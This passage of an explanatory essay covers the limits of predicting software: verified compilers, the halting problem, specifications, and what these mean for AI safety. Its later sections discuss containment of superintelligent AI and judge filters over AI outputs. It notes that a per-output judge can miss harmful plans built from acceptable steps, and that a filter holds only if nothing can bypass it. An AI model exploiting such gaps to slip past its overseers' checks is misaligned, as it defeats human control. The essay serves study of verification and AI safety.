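# Can software be made fully predictable? Guaranteeing code, compilers and processors, and what this means for trusting AI

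## What predicting a program means, and the three guarantees it needs

A computer program is a list of instructions that a machine carries out, and to predict a program is to state, before it runs, what it will do. People who build aircraft controls or payment systems want such statements to hold for every input, including those nobody has tried. The strictest way to achieve this is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do and under what conditions. Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* dates the first published proof of a compiler's correctness to 1967. One difficulty from the start has been that the machine does not execute the text a programmer writes.

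### From source code to processor

Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, such as C. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, a sequence of numbers that each stand for one small instruction, such as adding two values or jumping to another place in the program. The processor is the circuit that fetches these instructions and carries them out. Compiler writers and chip designers both work from the instruction set architecture (ISA), the published description of what each instruction does. RISC-V is an open ISA that many firms and universities use. RISC-V's *Introduction* presents it as an interface that software can use on many different chips. The ISA avoids details of any one chip's internals, such as the size of the blocks in which a processor fetches data from memory.

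Here is a small C function that returns the average of two numbers:

```c
int32_t average(int32_t a, int32_t b) {
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

The type `int32_t` means a whole number that occupies 32 binary digits, so it can range from -2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. A compiler for a 32-bit RISC-V processor might produce this:

```
add   a0, a0, a1    # a0 = a + b
srli  a1, a0, 31    # a1 = 1 if the sum is negative, otherwise 0
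add   a0, a0, a1    # add it, so that halving rounds towards zero
srai  a0, a0, 1     # halve
ret                 # hand a0 back to the caller
```

The compiler has replaced the division with a shift, since moving every binary digit one place to the right halves a number. It also adds two instructions, because a shift alone would round negative odd sums the wrong way. Translating even one line of C therefore involves some reasoning that could go wrong.

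When a program calls the function with a = 2,000,000,000 and b = 1,000,000,000, the true average, 1,500,000,000, fits in a signed 32-bit integer, but the sum, 3,000,000,000, does not. *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* specifies that RISC-V's ADD instruction keeps the low 32 bits of the result and does not report the overflow. Read as a signed number, those 32 bits are 3,000,000,000 − 2³² = −1,294,967,296. The function halves this and returns −647,483,648 as the average of two positive numbers.

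In this run, the processor did what its manual describes. The compiler broke no rules either, because signed overflow is undefined behaviour in C, which means the language standard doesn't define what the program should do. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, a program that overflows in this way "can do anything", and it can misbehave even before the overflow. The usual result on typical hardware is -647,483,648, but C does not guarantee it. The programmer made the mistake, by writing an operation on 32-bit numbers while thinking of ordinary whole numbers.

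This mistake is easy to make. In *Extra, Extra*, the software engineer Joshua Bloch (2006) describes finding the same line in code he had written for Java's standard library. The code was a binary search, which looks up an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. The line had been there for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls* contained the same bug for two decades, in a program that Bentley had proved correct and tested. The bug only appears on lists of about a billion entries or more, and nobody had lists that long in the 1980s.

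### Four things "predictable" can mean

People who ask for predictable software may be asking for any of four properties, and a program can have one without the others.

**Determinism.** A deterministic program gives the same result every time from the same starting state and inputs. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, build the idea up from single statements. They describe the effect of x ← x + 1 with a Hoare triple, a before-and-after formula:

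{x = A} x ← x + 1 {x = A + 1}

If x held A before a statement that adds 1 to x, it holds A + 1 afterwards. Ladkin and colleagues also require every other variable to keep its value, a condition the notation leaves out. Otherwise, the state of memory after the statement would be unknown. If every statement in a program has a meaning of this kind, the starting state and the inputs determine the program's full sequence of states. Ladkin and colleagues call such a program "nominally deterministic".

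The word "nominally" is needed because on a real machine the same inputs give the same results only under further conditions. Their partial list includes hardware without intermittent faults, no databases or clocks whose contents differ between runs, and no race conditions (where the result depends on which of two simultaneous activities finishes first). They mention the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose race condition killed patients. Entropic Thoughts' *Software Never Fails* uses the same machine as an example of software behaving consistently, because the fault had been in the design all along and appeared whenever an operator typed fast enough. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as an input, since the machine's behaviour looks reproducible only if the exact timing of the keystrokes counts as well as the keys.

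Either way, determinism is a weak property. The averaging function has it, and returns -647,483,648 for that pair of numbers every single time.

**Correctness.** Leroy defines this for a compiled program C and a specification Spec. C satisfies Spec if C cannot "go wrong" (for instance by reading outside an array) and every behaviour it can show is one that Spec allows. With C ⇓ B for "C executes with observable behaviour B", that is:

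C ⊨ Spec if C is safe and, for all B, C ⇓ B ⟹ Spec(B)

The claim must hold for all runs, so a single bad run refutes it. The averaging function fails the specification "return the true average, rounded towards zero, for every pair of 32-bit integers", but it meets a narrower one that permits only pairs whose sum fits in 32 bits. A correct program need not be deterministic, since a specification may allow several behaviours for the same input.

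**Bounds on time and memory.** A correct answer can come too late to be useful, or need more memory than the machine has. Proofs of correctness often don't cover time or memory. For example, Leroy and his colleagues have largely proved the C compiler CompCert correct. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, the proof covers whether and how the program ends, its input and output, and its accesses to certain variables that may stand for hardware devices, but explicitly excludes execution time and memory consumption. An engineer could prove a brake controller correct, compile it with CompCert, and still not know whether the command to brake comes after a millisecond or a second.

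**Foresight of every output.** This is the strongest demand, that somebody can say what the program will output before it does so. Plenty of deterministic programs defeat it. Ladkin and colleagues give the example of a pseudo-random number generator, which produces the same number each time from the same prompt, though programmers design it so that no available method of working out that number is quicker than running the generator. Their other example is a loop that starts with x = 0.534, applies

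x ← λ(1 − x²) − 1

a very large number of times, and outputs 1 if x ends up below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For suitable values of λ this rule is chaotic. With λ = 2, a small error in x roughly doubles at each step on average, so the 53 binary digits of precision in a standard floating-point number are used up after about fifty steps. From then on the computed x has no useful relation to the mathematically true x, and the only practical way to learn the program's answer is to run it. (For some questions about programs no general method of answering exists at all, however much computing power anyone has.)

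An engineer who can't foresee each output may still be able to estimate how often a program will fail. Ladkin and colleagues argue that statistics has a place in reasoning about deterministic software, and the averaging function shows why. If its two inputs are random 32-bit integers, about a quarter of all pairs overflow and give a wrong answer. If they are positions in a list of a few thousand names, none do. So a deterministic function can have a failure rate, and the rate depends on who uses it and for what.

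### Why one line depends on so many layers

In *On the Unreliability of Programs*, the essayist Gwern considers how an even simpler line than the average could fail. The line, `x+x==2*x`, checks that adding a number to itself gives the same result as doubling it. Some failures could come from the source code. The variable x may never have been given a value, or it may hold text instead of a number. In JavaScript, if x is the text "1", x + x gives "11" but 2 × x gives 2, because the language silently converts the text to a number when multiplying. One of the letters may be a Cyrillic character that looks exactly like a Latin x. Using integers of unlimited size prevents overflow, but then the result may not fit in memory.

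Other items on the list come from the compiler, which may have deleted the check because it is "obviously" true, or applied a rule of algebra that floating-point numbers do not obey. Others come from the hardware. For several years, building Gwern's website occasionally crashed in old and apparently correct code because of a bad memory chip that ordinary use never stressed enough to expose. Gwern adds that operators of very large data centres have processor cores that sometimes add or multiply wrongly.

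Gwern has written far fewer than a trillion lines of code and made many of these errors, and concludes that even the simplest line goes wrong more often than once in a trillion times. This is a rather loose estimate, because it averages over a career's worth of code, most of it harder than `x+x==2*x`, and the list gives no rate for any single item. The list does show how many separate things have to be right at once. Some of the errors, such as running last week's build by mistake, are not faults in the code, the compiler or the processor.

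### The argument for three guarantees

With these pieces in place, the case for guaranteeing every layer goes as follows.

1. What a program does on a given input depends on its source code, the compiler that translated it and the processor that runs it.
2. An error in any one of these can make the running program depart from what somebody has shown about the other two.
3. Full prediction leaves no room for such a departure.
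4. Full prediction therefore needs a guarantee for the code, a guarantee for the compiler and a guarantee for the processor.

The averaging function shows why step 2 is plausible. Suppose somebody repairs the overflow and proves the repaired source code correct. If the compiler then omits the rounding correction for negative sums, the program gives wrong answers for some inputs although the proof contains no mistake. This is called a miscompilation, where the compiler silently produces machine code that does not do what a correct source program specifies. CompCert cites a 1995 report in which the makers of a compiler test suite found defects in integer division in twelve of the twenty commercial compilers they evaluated.

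Such errors can also be deliberate. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson (1984) described altering a C compiler so that it added a back door when compiling the Unix login program. The altered compiler also added the same alteration to any new copy of itself built from clean source code, so reading the source of either program would not have revealed the tampering. Thompson pointed out that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could be altered in the same way, and that tampering is harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

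One error doesn't make everything else worthless, though. A compiler bug in text handling does no harm to a function that only adds and divides. But for any run that might trigger the bug, we can no longer infer from correct source code that the running program is correct. Since nobody knows where the undiscovered bugs are, in practice that can mean any run.

Counting three guarantees is also a simplification. Under RISC-V, a program's behaviour also depends on its execution environment, including the initial state, the accessible memory and the handling of interrupts. This environment often includes an operating system. CompCert's proof does not cover the assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a file the machine can run. "Compiler" in the argument therefore has to stand for every tool that turns source code into a runnable file, and "processor" for everything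 that determines how that file runs.

We can do without the compiler's guarantee if we check the machine code directly. Leroy observes that testers already do this, since they test the executable, so rigorous testing should expose the compiler's errors along with the programmer's. But testing cannot cover all inputs even for the averaging function, which has 2⁶⁴ possible input pairs. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A proof about the machine code would cover every pair. So step 4 more precisely requires a guarantee that the machine code is right, and a guaranteed compiler is one way to get it.

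With all three guarantees, an engineer would know only that the program meets its specification. Guaranteeing limits on its time and memory use takes separate work, and predicting every output may be impossible, as with the random number generator.

People draw two opposing conclusions about AI from this line of thought. One is that intelligent software cannot be trusted, since nobody will ever predict it fully. Similar academic arguments start from formal definitions and the limits of computation, and have little to do with compilers or chips. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, trust as the assumption that the system is safe, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that always matches or exceeds human capability. They find the three incompatible under these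 definitions. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, discusses a paper in which Alfonseca and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that a sufficiently complex AI will never act unsafely. CSER disputes the popular reading of that paper, that it is impossible to design complex AI without unintended consequences.

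The other conclusion is that the guarantees have to come first. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want developers to build AGI that provably satisfies requirements set by people. They expect this to become feasible soon, with AI helping to write the proofs, and they call it the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

Besides the four steps, both conclusions need the premise that trusting a system requires predicting it fully. Whether that premise is at all plausible depends on which of the four kinds of prediction its defenders mean.

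## What mathematics says cannot be predicted, and what it leaves open

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing separately proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem. Many claims that software is unpredictable in principle, including most of those about AI, go back to this proof. The proof is short, and its details matter because popular accounts often overstate what it establishes.

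### The halting problem

A checker for halting would take the text of any program P and any input x, and return True if P eventually stops on x and False if P runs forever. It would have to finish every time and never be wrong. Running P is not enough, because a program that has run for a year may still stop tomorrow.

Suppose somebody has written such a checker and named it `halts`. Then anybody can write this program:

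```python
def contrary(P):
    if halts(P, P):
        while True:
            pass        # loop forever
    else:
        return          # stop at once
```

`contrary` takes the text of a program P, uses the checker to find out whether P would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Since a program's text is ordinary data, we can run `contrary` on its own text.

1. If `halts(contrary, contrary)` returns True, then `contrary` loops forever, and the checker was wrong.
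2. If it returns False, then `contrary` stops at once, and the checker was wrong again.

The checker must return one or the other, so it is wrong about at least one program. The argument applies to any checker, so nobody can write one that is right about every program, however fast their computer is.

### From halting to other behaviour

Engineers usually care about something more specific than halting, such as whether a program ever deletes a file or fires a thruster. Call this action X, and suppose that `never_does_X` is a checker that always finishes and is always right. Given any P and x, we can write:

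```python
def Q():
    simulate(P, x)      # run P on x in isolation, so that P itself can't do X
    do_X()
```

Q reaches its last line only if P stops on x. So Q never does X exactly when P runs forever on x, and `never_does_X(Q)` would solve the halting problem for P and x. Since no program can do that for all P and x, `never_does_X` cannot exist. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

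Henry Rice proved the general result in 1953. Rice's theorem covers every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Pressler, in *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, gives the example that no algorithm can tell whether a program's output is always the square of its input. To prove the theorem, replace `do_X()` with a program A that has the property. If P stops, the combined program computes the same thing as A. If P runs forever, the combined program never returns anything. As long as a program that never returns anything lacks the property, a checker for the property would again reveal whether P stops. (If such a program has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

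So for any such property, no single method gives the right answer in finite time for every program. A method can still work for only some programs, or sometimes return "don't know". It can also reject some harmless programs along with all the harmful ones, as compilers do when they reject a program because of a type error in a line that would never have run.

### Why particular programs can still be predictable

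*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) draws a much stronger conclusion from the halting problem, that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". The averaging function from the previous section is a counterexample. Its machine code has five instructions and no loop, so it always stops, and we can work out a formula for its result on every pair of inputs without running it. The halting problem rules out a method that works for all programs, but a particular program may still be predictable. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly claims that any sufficiently expressive formal AI system will show undecidable behaviour. But a language that can express undecidable problems can also express the averaging function, so whether we can predict the behaviour depends on the program written in it.

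People have also settled many individual cases of undecidable problems. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. The size of the table depends on the machine's number of states. The busy beaver problem is to find how much a machine with a given number of states can do before it stops, starting from a blank tape. No algorithm solves it for every number of states. When *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) discussed the problem, the five-state record was a machine that stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and researchers hadn't ruled out that one of about 40 others would beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, proved that no five-state machine runs for longer and then stops, and checked the proof by computer.

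A few individual programs do resist proof. Pressler describes one that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, the axioms that most mathematicians accept, and stops if it finds one. If ZFC is consistent, the program runs forever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, this cannot be proved from ZFC. Stefan O'Rear reduced such a program to a Turing machine with 1,919 states, which Pressler compares to 100 to 200 lines of Python. Anyone who accepts the consistency of ZFC as a further axiom can prove that the program never stops, so Pressler's conclusion that mathematics can never determine its behaviour is a bit too strong.

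Engineers choose which programs to write, so they can keep a program like this out of a brake controller and insist on programs that come with a proof.

### Languages in which every program stops

One way to choose well is to use a restricted language. In a total language, every loop or repeated call must have something that counts down, so every program stops. The halting problem then disappears, because the answer is always yes. But other questions about behaviour can remain as hard as before. Here is a version of an example that Pressler gives:

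```python
def split(n):                       # n is an even number above 2
    for i in range(2, n - 1):
        if is_prime(i) and is_prime(n - i):
            return i
    crash()
```

The function looks for two prime numbers that add up to n. Its loop runs at most n − 3 times, and testing whether a number is prime takes a limited number of steps, so the function cannot run forever. It crashes for some n if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. Mathematicians have been trying to prove the conjecture since the eighteenth century.

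Pressler also points out that anyone can make a program total by adding a counter that stops each loop after, say, 2¹⁰⁰ rounds. At a billion rounds a second, a loop would take about 40 trillion years to reach that limit. So a guarantee that a program stops is of little use to an engineer without a reasonable limit on how long it takes.

### Finite memory and the number of cases

The halting theorem is about machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. If it is deterministic and returns to an earlier state with no new input, it will repeat itself forever. So, in principle, one can find out whether a program on a real machine ever stops by running it until it stops or repeats a state.

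The trouble is the number of states. One megabyte of memory is about 8.4 million bits, so the number of possible states has about 2.5 million digits. Even without counting memory, the inputs alone can be too many, as they were for the averaging function. With two 64-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, there are

2⁶⁴ × 2⁶⁴ = 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸

possible input pairs. At 10¹² pairs a second, testing all of them takes 3.4 × 10²⁶ seconds, or about 10¹⁹ years. This is several hundred million times the age of the universe.

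A program can be predictable even when it has too many possible inputs to check one by one. We know that 64-bit addition gives the same result whichever number comes first, without having to try 10³⁸ pairs. The proof takes a few lines because it uses the structure of addition, and it would be just as short for 128-bit numbers. Other programs may or may not allow a similar shortcut.

### How much work a prediction takes

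In general, there may be no shortcut. Pressler proves this by adapting the halting argument to a time limit. Suppose a checker could always tell, in clearly fewer than n steps, whether a program stops within n steps. We could then write a version of `contrary` that stops at once if the checker returns False, and otherwise keeps going for more than n steps. When run on its own text, it would again make the checker wrong. So a checker that works for all programs sometimes needs about n steps, which is as long as running the program takes. (Pressler's version of the proof ignores the extra time that a checker needs to simulate another program.)

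Particular programs can be much easier to predict. A loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n takes n steps, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same answer straight away.

Even small programs that use few language features can be hard to check. Pressler's example uses only true/false variables and function calls, with no loops or recursion. It tests whether for every a there is a b such that for every c there is a d, and so on through six variables, that makes a formula true. It does this by trying both values of each variable. With six variables there are at most 64 combinations to try, but with a hundred there could be about 10³⁰. Questions of this kind are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory. In the worst case, all known methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

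Dividing a program into modules doesn't remove this difficulty in general, according to a 2005 result that Pressler cites. In the Goldbach example, `is_prime` can be correct and easy to understand without helping us much with `split`. Pressler concludes that no generally useful language makes every program feasible to verify, but that we can still verify some programs for some properties. All these results concern the worst case, so they don't show how hard it is to check a program designed to be easy to check.

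The mathematician and software developer Stephen Wolfram thinks that hard cases are common. Wolfram uses the term computational irreducibility for behaviour that nobody can work out faster than by running the program. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, published in July 2026, Wolfram looks for it in tiny Turing machines. One three-state machine seems to add 1 to its input, but turns 7 into 9. A four-state machine adds 1 to every input up to 62, but turns 63 into 72. Another machine works normally until the input 151 sends it into an infinite loop. Anyone who had tested only the first few dozen inputs would have trusted the last two machines.

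These examples are good evidence that testing can mislead even about very simple programs. They are weaker evidence about software that people write, because Wolfram found the machines by searching through all possible rules, and engineers don't choose programs that way. The claim that irreducibility is everywhere rests on Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, an unproved hypothesis.

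Wolfram also found programs that can be shown to work. Seventeen two-state machines correctly add 1, and Wolfram proves this formally for all of them. In another example, a row of coloured cells changes step by step under a fixed rule meant to double the length of any starting block. The pattern inside looks random, and the time it takes to settle varies irregularly. However, the edge of the pattern can only stay in place or move inwards, and from this Wolfram argues that the doubling always works, even though we can't foresee the steps that lead to it.

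Wolfram asks why anyone would run a program whose behaviour they could completely foresee. People still run programs they have proved correct because they need the output. For example, someone who has proved that a sorting program always sorts still has to run it to sort their own list.

### Foreseeing the moves of a stronger player

The arguments about intelligent systems that come closest to everyday experience don't use the halting problem. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" which actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, they could make the same decisions themselves. They would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts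 its definition.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, calls a similar idea Vinge's principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* applies it to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict each of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't do that. But according to *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016), they knew how the program searched through possible continuations of the game, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and was effective at it. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an observer can become more sure of the game's outcome while becoming less sure of the next move.

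The principle holds only for a predictor without enough computing power. Anyone with a copy of a deterministic chess program and a similar computer can predict the program's next move by running the copy, even if they play chess badly.

A more important gap, for systems designed to be provable, is that we can prove a property of all a system's possible actions without predicting which one it will take. Programmers who would lose every game to their chess program can still prove that it only makes legal moves. Arbital recommends the same approach for an AI that designs its own successor. The successor's actions should appear only in general statements of the form "whatever it does, the following holds". Yampolskiy accepts that we can sometimes predict outcomes, or do better than chance statistically, but still concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility".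 This doesn't follow if safety is a property that we can prove for all of a system's possible actions at once.

### Containment and rules of conduct

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the halting problem directly. In their model, a superintelligent machine runs a program R on an input D, which describes the state of the world. The machine is containable if some control strategy stops it whenever R(D) would harm humans and lets it act in all other cases. Their proof is the reduction above, with "harm humans" as action X. They build a program that first runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then does something harmful, so anyone who could always predict harm could also solve the halting problem. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that this proves the result "only for arbitrary programs".

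Alfonseca and colleagues get from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate any Turing machine and that its language contains an operation that harms humans. The theorem can then apply even to one fixed program, because D may contain any Turing machine for R to run before it does harm. But their definition of containment is very demanding, because the strategy must also allow every harmless run. The theorem doesn't rule out a strategy that shuts the machine down after an hour, or one that permits only actions from a short approved list, because these strategies will block some harmless runs.

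Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling, and that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change couldn't operate under such limits. This may be true, but it is a judgement about usefulness and doesn't follow from the theorem.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (Jilk, 2016) gives a more general model. An agent acts, perceives the result and acts again, which produces a history of actions and perceptions. Some histories count as good, and the model requires that a good action always be available. Jilk uses Rice's theorem to argue that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will always keep its history good.

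Jilk states that people may still be able to prove this for a particular agent. The proof would be easy for an agent that never does anything. For a useful agent it could take a lot of work, since its developers would need a new proof after each change to the code. If the agent learns, the proof must also cover everything it might learn from.

One of Jilk's points does affect systems designed to be provable. If an agent can build other agents, its rules must determine which ones it may build, and no procedure can correctly sort all possible programs into good and bad. Jilk considers requiring each successor to carry the same safety mechanism as the original, which would limit the kinds of successor the agent could build. Allowing only successors that come with a proof would limit the choice too, since it would exclude some good ones.

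### Self-reference and incompressible data

Panigrahy and Sharan show that safety, trust and AGI, as they define them, are incompatible. They consider a system A that judges whether programs always stop and may answer "don't know". They then write a program that runs A on the program's own text. The program loops forever if A approves it and stops otherwise. If A is safe, it cannot approve the program, because the program would then loop forever. The program therefore stops. People who trust A can follow this argument and prove that the program stops, but A can never approve it. Under the paper's definition, an AGI must have some chance of solving every problem that a person can provably solve, so A is not an AGI.

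The theorem applies to systems with a proof of safety, but it limits them only slightly. A stays safe by answering "don't know" about a program built around A itself, and another checker could easily approve the same program. Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding paths through networks, and they say that safety, trust and AGI may be compatible under looser definitions.

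Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a limit on checking even single outputs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a piece of data x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a short loop prints them, while a million random coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list. Hasan combines an input, an AI system's output and a safety policy into one string x, and writes P(x) for "the output complies with the policy". The theorem is that, for any fixed sound system of proof and any large enough n, no proof exists of a statement of the form

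P(x) and K(x) > n

The proof adapts an argument that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. Suppose such proofs existed for n = 1,000,000. We could write a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one, then prints the x in it. This program might be 10,000 bits long, including the few dozen bits needed to write down n. But then a program of 10,000 bits prints x, which contradicts the proof that x needs more than a million.

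Hasan infers from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity. This doesn't follow, because the statement that can't be proved is K(x) > n, and a verifier only has to prove P(x). Suppose the policy is that the output must be an exact copy of the input. For a million random bits, x is almost certainly very complex, but a simple program can compare the two copies in a fraction of a second. The same is true of any policy that a program can check, since a record of the completed check is a proof. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each output, which would be impossible if P(x) had no proof.

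In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) reports, from work in progress, that even simplified forms of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. As with Pressler's results, a particular system could still be easy to check.

### AI systems that always stop

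In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no method can check every AI system. They propose building systems only from parts and operations with proven properties, so that the resulting systems have those properties too. Their example is a feed-forward neural network, which always stops because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers of arithmetic. If the input has L bits, somebody could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and check each output.

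Melo and colleagues call this decidable but intractable. Even a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 6,272 bits, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images.

Loops can undo the guarantee. A chatbot's language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker or reaches the maximum number of pieces that developers normally set. But an agent program may call the model again and again with no limit. Melo and colleagues would add an overall counter, or build the system so that it eventually settles into a final state. They suggest a practical limit, something like 2⁸⁰ states instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ states would take about 38,000 years to go through at 10¹² states a second.

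So making an AI system stop is fairly easy, but that doesn't make it feasible to check the system exhaustively. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that halting doesn't guarantee alignment either. Their more practical proposal is a filter, in which a "judge" program checks each input and output. If the judge rejects an output, the system returns a harmless substitute that the judge accepts. Jilk proposes a similar "deontological governor", which checks an agent's next action against its whole history. Such a filter works however the AI produces its outputs, provided the AI and the judge both finish and nothing can bypass or alter the filter. Developers then only need a proof about the filter, which can be much smaller than the AI and doesn't change when the AI learns.

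The guarantee covers only what the judge checks, so a judge that checks one output at a time can miss a harmful plan made up of acceptable steps. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty, because someone has to specify acceptable outputs precisely enough for a program to check them.

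## Stating what the program should do

A proof about a program compares it with a specification, so somebody has to write the specification first. The averaging function from the first section meets one specification and fails another, and nobody can tell from the code which was intended.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

A function's specification usually has two parts. The precondition is what must be true when the function starts, and the postcondition is what must be true when it returns. The caller is responsible for the first and the function's author for the second. If a caller breaks the precondition, the specification guarantees nothing about the result.

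Here is a specification for the averaging function. The returned number is r, and a + b means the sum of a and b as ordinary whole numbers of unlimited size:

```
precondition:   -2^31 <= a + b <= 2^31 - 1
postcondition:  r = (a + b) / 2, rounded towards zero,
                and the rest of the program's memory is unchanged
```

The C function meets this specification. A version that adds in 64 bits before halving would meet it even without the precondition.

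The words "ordinary whole numbers" matter because a postcondition written in the programming language's own 32-bit arithmetic can contain the same overflow as the program. In Java, sums that are too large wrap round to negative numbers. If the postcondition were `r == (a + b) / 2` in that arithmetic, with no precondition, it would hold even when the average of two positive numbers came out negative, and a proof of correctness would succeed.

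An invariant is a condition that stays true throughout a computation. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook about proving programs correct, has a simple example. Insertion sort takes numbers one at a time and inserts each into a list that is already in order. The function `insert` puts the new number in front of the first number that isn't smaller, so inserting 2 into [1, 3] gives [1, 2, 3]. But inserting 3 into [5, 1] gives [3, 5, 1], which is out of order because the caller broke the precondition that the list must already be in order. The invariant is that the list built so far is in order. This is true of the empty list at the start, and every insertion keeps it true, so it is true at the end however many numbers there are.

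The specification of a program that controls equipment also needs assumptions about the program's surroundings. A heating controller's specification might assume that the thermometer is accurate to half a degree and sends a reading every second. These assumptions work like preconditions, except that no caller can make them true. If the thermometer gets stuck at 15 degrees, the room will overheat even though the proof about the controller is correct.

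### Specifying a sorting function

Suppose somebody wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and writes only this postcondition:

```
for all positions i < j:  output[i] <= output[j]
```

The following program meets it for every input:

```python
def sort(xs):
    return []
```

A program that always returns an empty list is useless, but proving that its output is in order is trivial, because an empty list has no pair of numbers that could be out of order.

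Adding a requirement that the output be as long as the input is not enough. In *Another classic mis-specification*, a lecture slide from the University of Washington, a program meets that requirement by overwriting an array of n numbers with 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n. Requiring instead that the output contain the same values as the input is also too weak, because the function could drop duplicates and turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. *Case Study*, a tutorial for the programming language F*, deliberately starts from a similar specification that also allows this. Even both requirements together are too weak, since they allow [3, 1, 3] to become [1, 1, 3].

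The repair is to require a permutation, which means that every value must appear exactly as often in the output as in the input. Software Foundations defines a sorting algorithm as a function f with two properties:

```
for every list xs:  f(xs) is a permutation of xs, and
                    f(xs) is in order
```

For a list of numbers, this determines the output completely, because there is only one way to put them in order. It may not for other data: if a company sorts its staff by department, people in the same department can come out in any order. A user who had already sorted the list by surname might want to keep that order within each department, and would need to add a condition to guarantee it.

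The repaired specification also sets no time limit. A program could meet it by trying arrangements one by one until it finds one in order. Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so sorting them this way would take up to 77 years at a billion arrangements per second.

### Smith's argument about models

We found each gap in the sorting specification by thinking of an output that nobody would want. The computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith argues in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that no proof can find such gaps for us. He wrote the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, when the United States was planning a missile defence system that would need an estimated ten million lines of code.

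To write a program, a programmer first forms a model of some part of the world. The model has to leave some things out, since nobody could use one that included everything. A program that sets drug doses might assume that absorption is proportional to the patient's weight, but the patient's body may absorb the drug at some other rate. Traffic lights that detect cars by their metal rely on a model of traffic that doesn't quite fit bicycles, which contain too little iron. Because the program acts in the real world, whether it does the right thing depends on how well it fits the model and on how well the model fits the world.

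A proof of correctness covers only the fit between a program and a model. The specification and the program both use the model's terms, one to describe what should happen and the other to describe how to make it happen, and the proof shows that the two descriptions are compatible. Smith would call this "relative consistency", and considers it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call it correctness. According to Smith, there is no theory of how models relate to the world, and it isn't clear that such a theory could be formal.

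Smith gives the example of a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, tries it on 14, and gets 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. The programmer then adds that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version returns −1 and −14. If we also rule out negative numbers, 13 has no permitted answer, so no program can meet the specification without a precondition that excludes prime numbers.

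Smith also imagines ordering a refrigerator under a contract so precise that any product meeting it would be acceptable. The buyer might specify the temperature, power, cost and volume, but forget to say that the refrigerator mustn't fling projectiles when someone opens the door. A specification can be too strict as well. If the temperature must always stay between 3 and 6 degrees, any refrigerator will violate the specification when someone unplugs it or puts a working toaster inside. People reading a contract fill these gaps with common sense, but a proof uses only what is written down.

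### The 1960 false alarm

Smith's main example is the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, whose first radar station was at Thule in Greenland. On 5 October 1960, days after it started operating, the station reported a possible Soviet missile attack because its radar had detected the rising moon.

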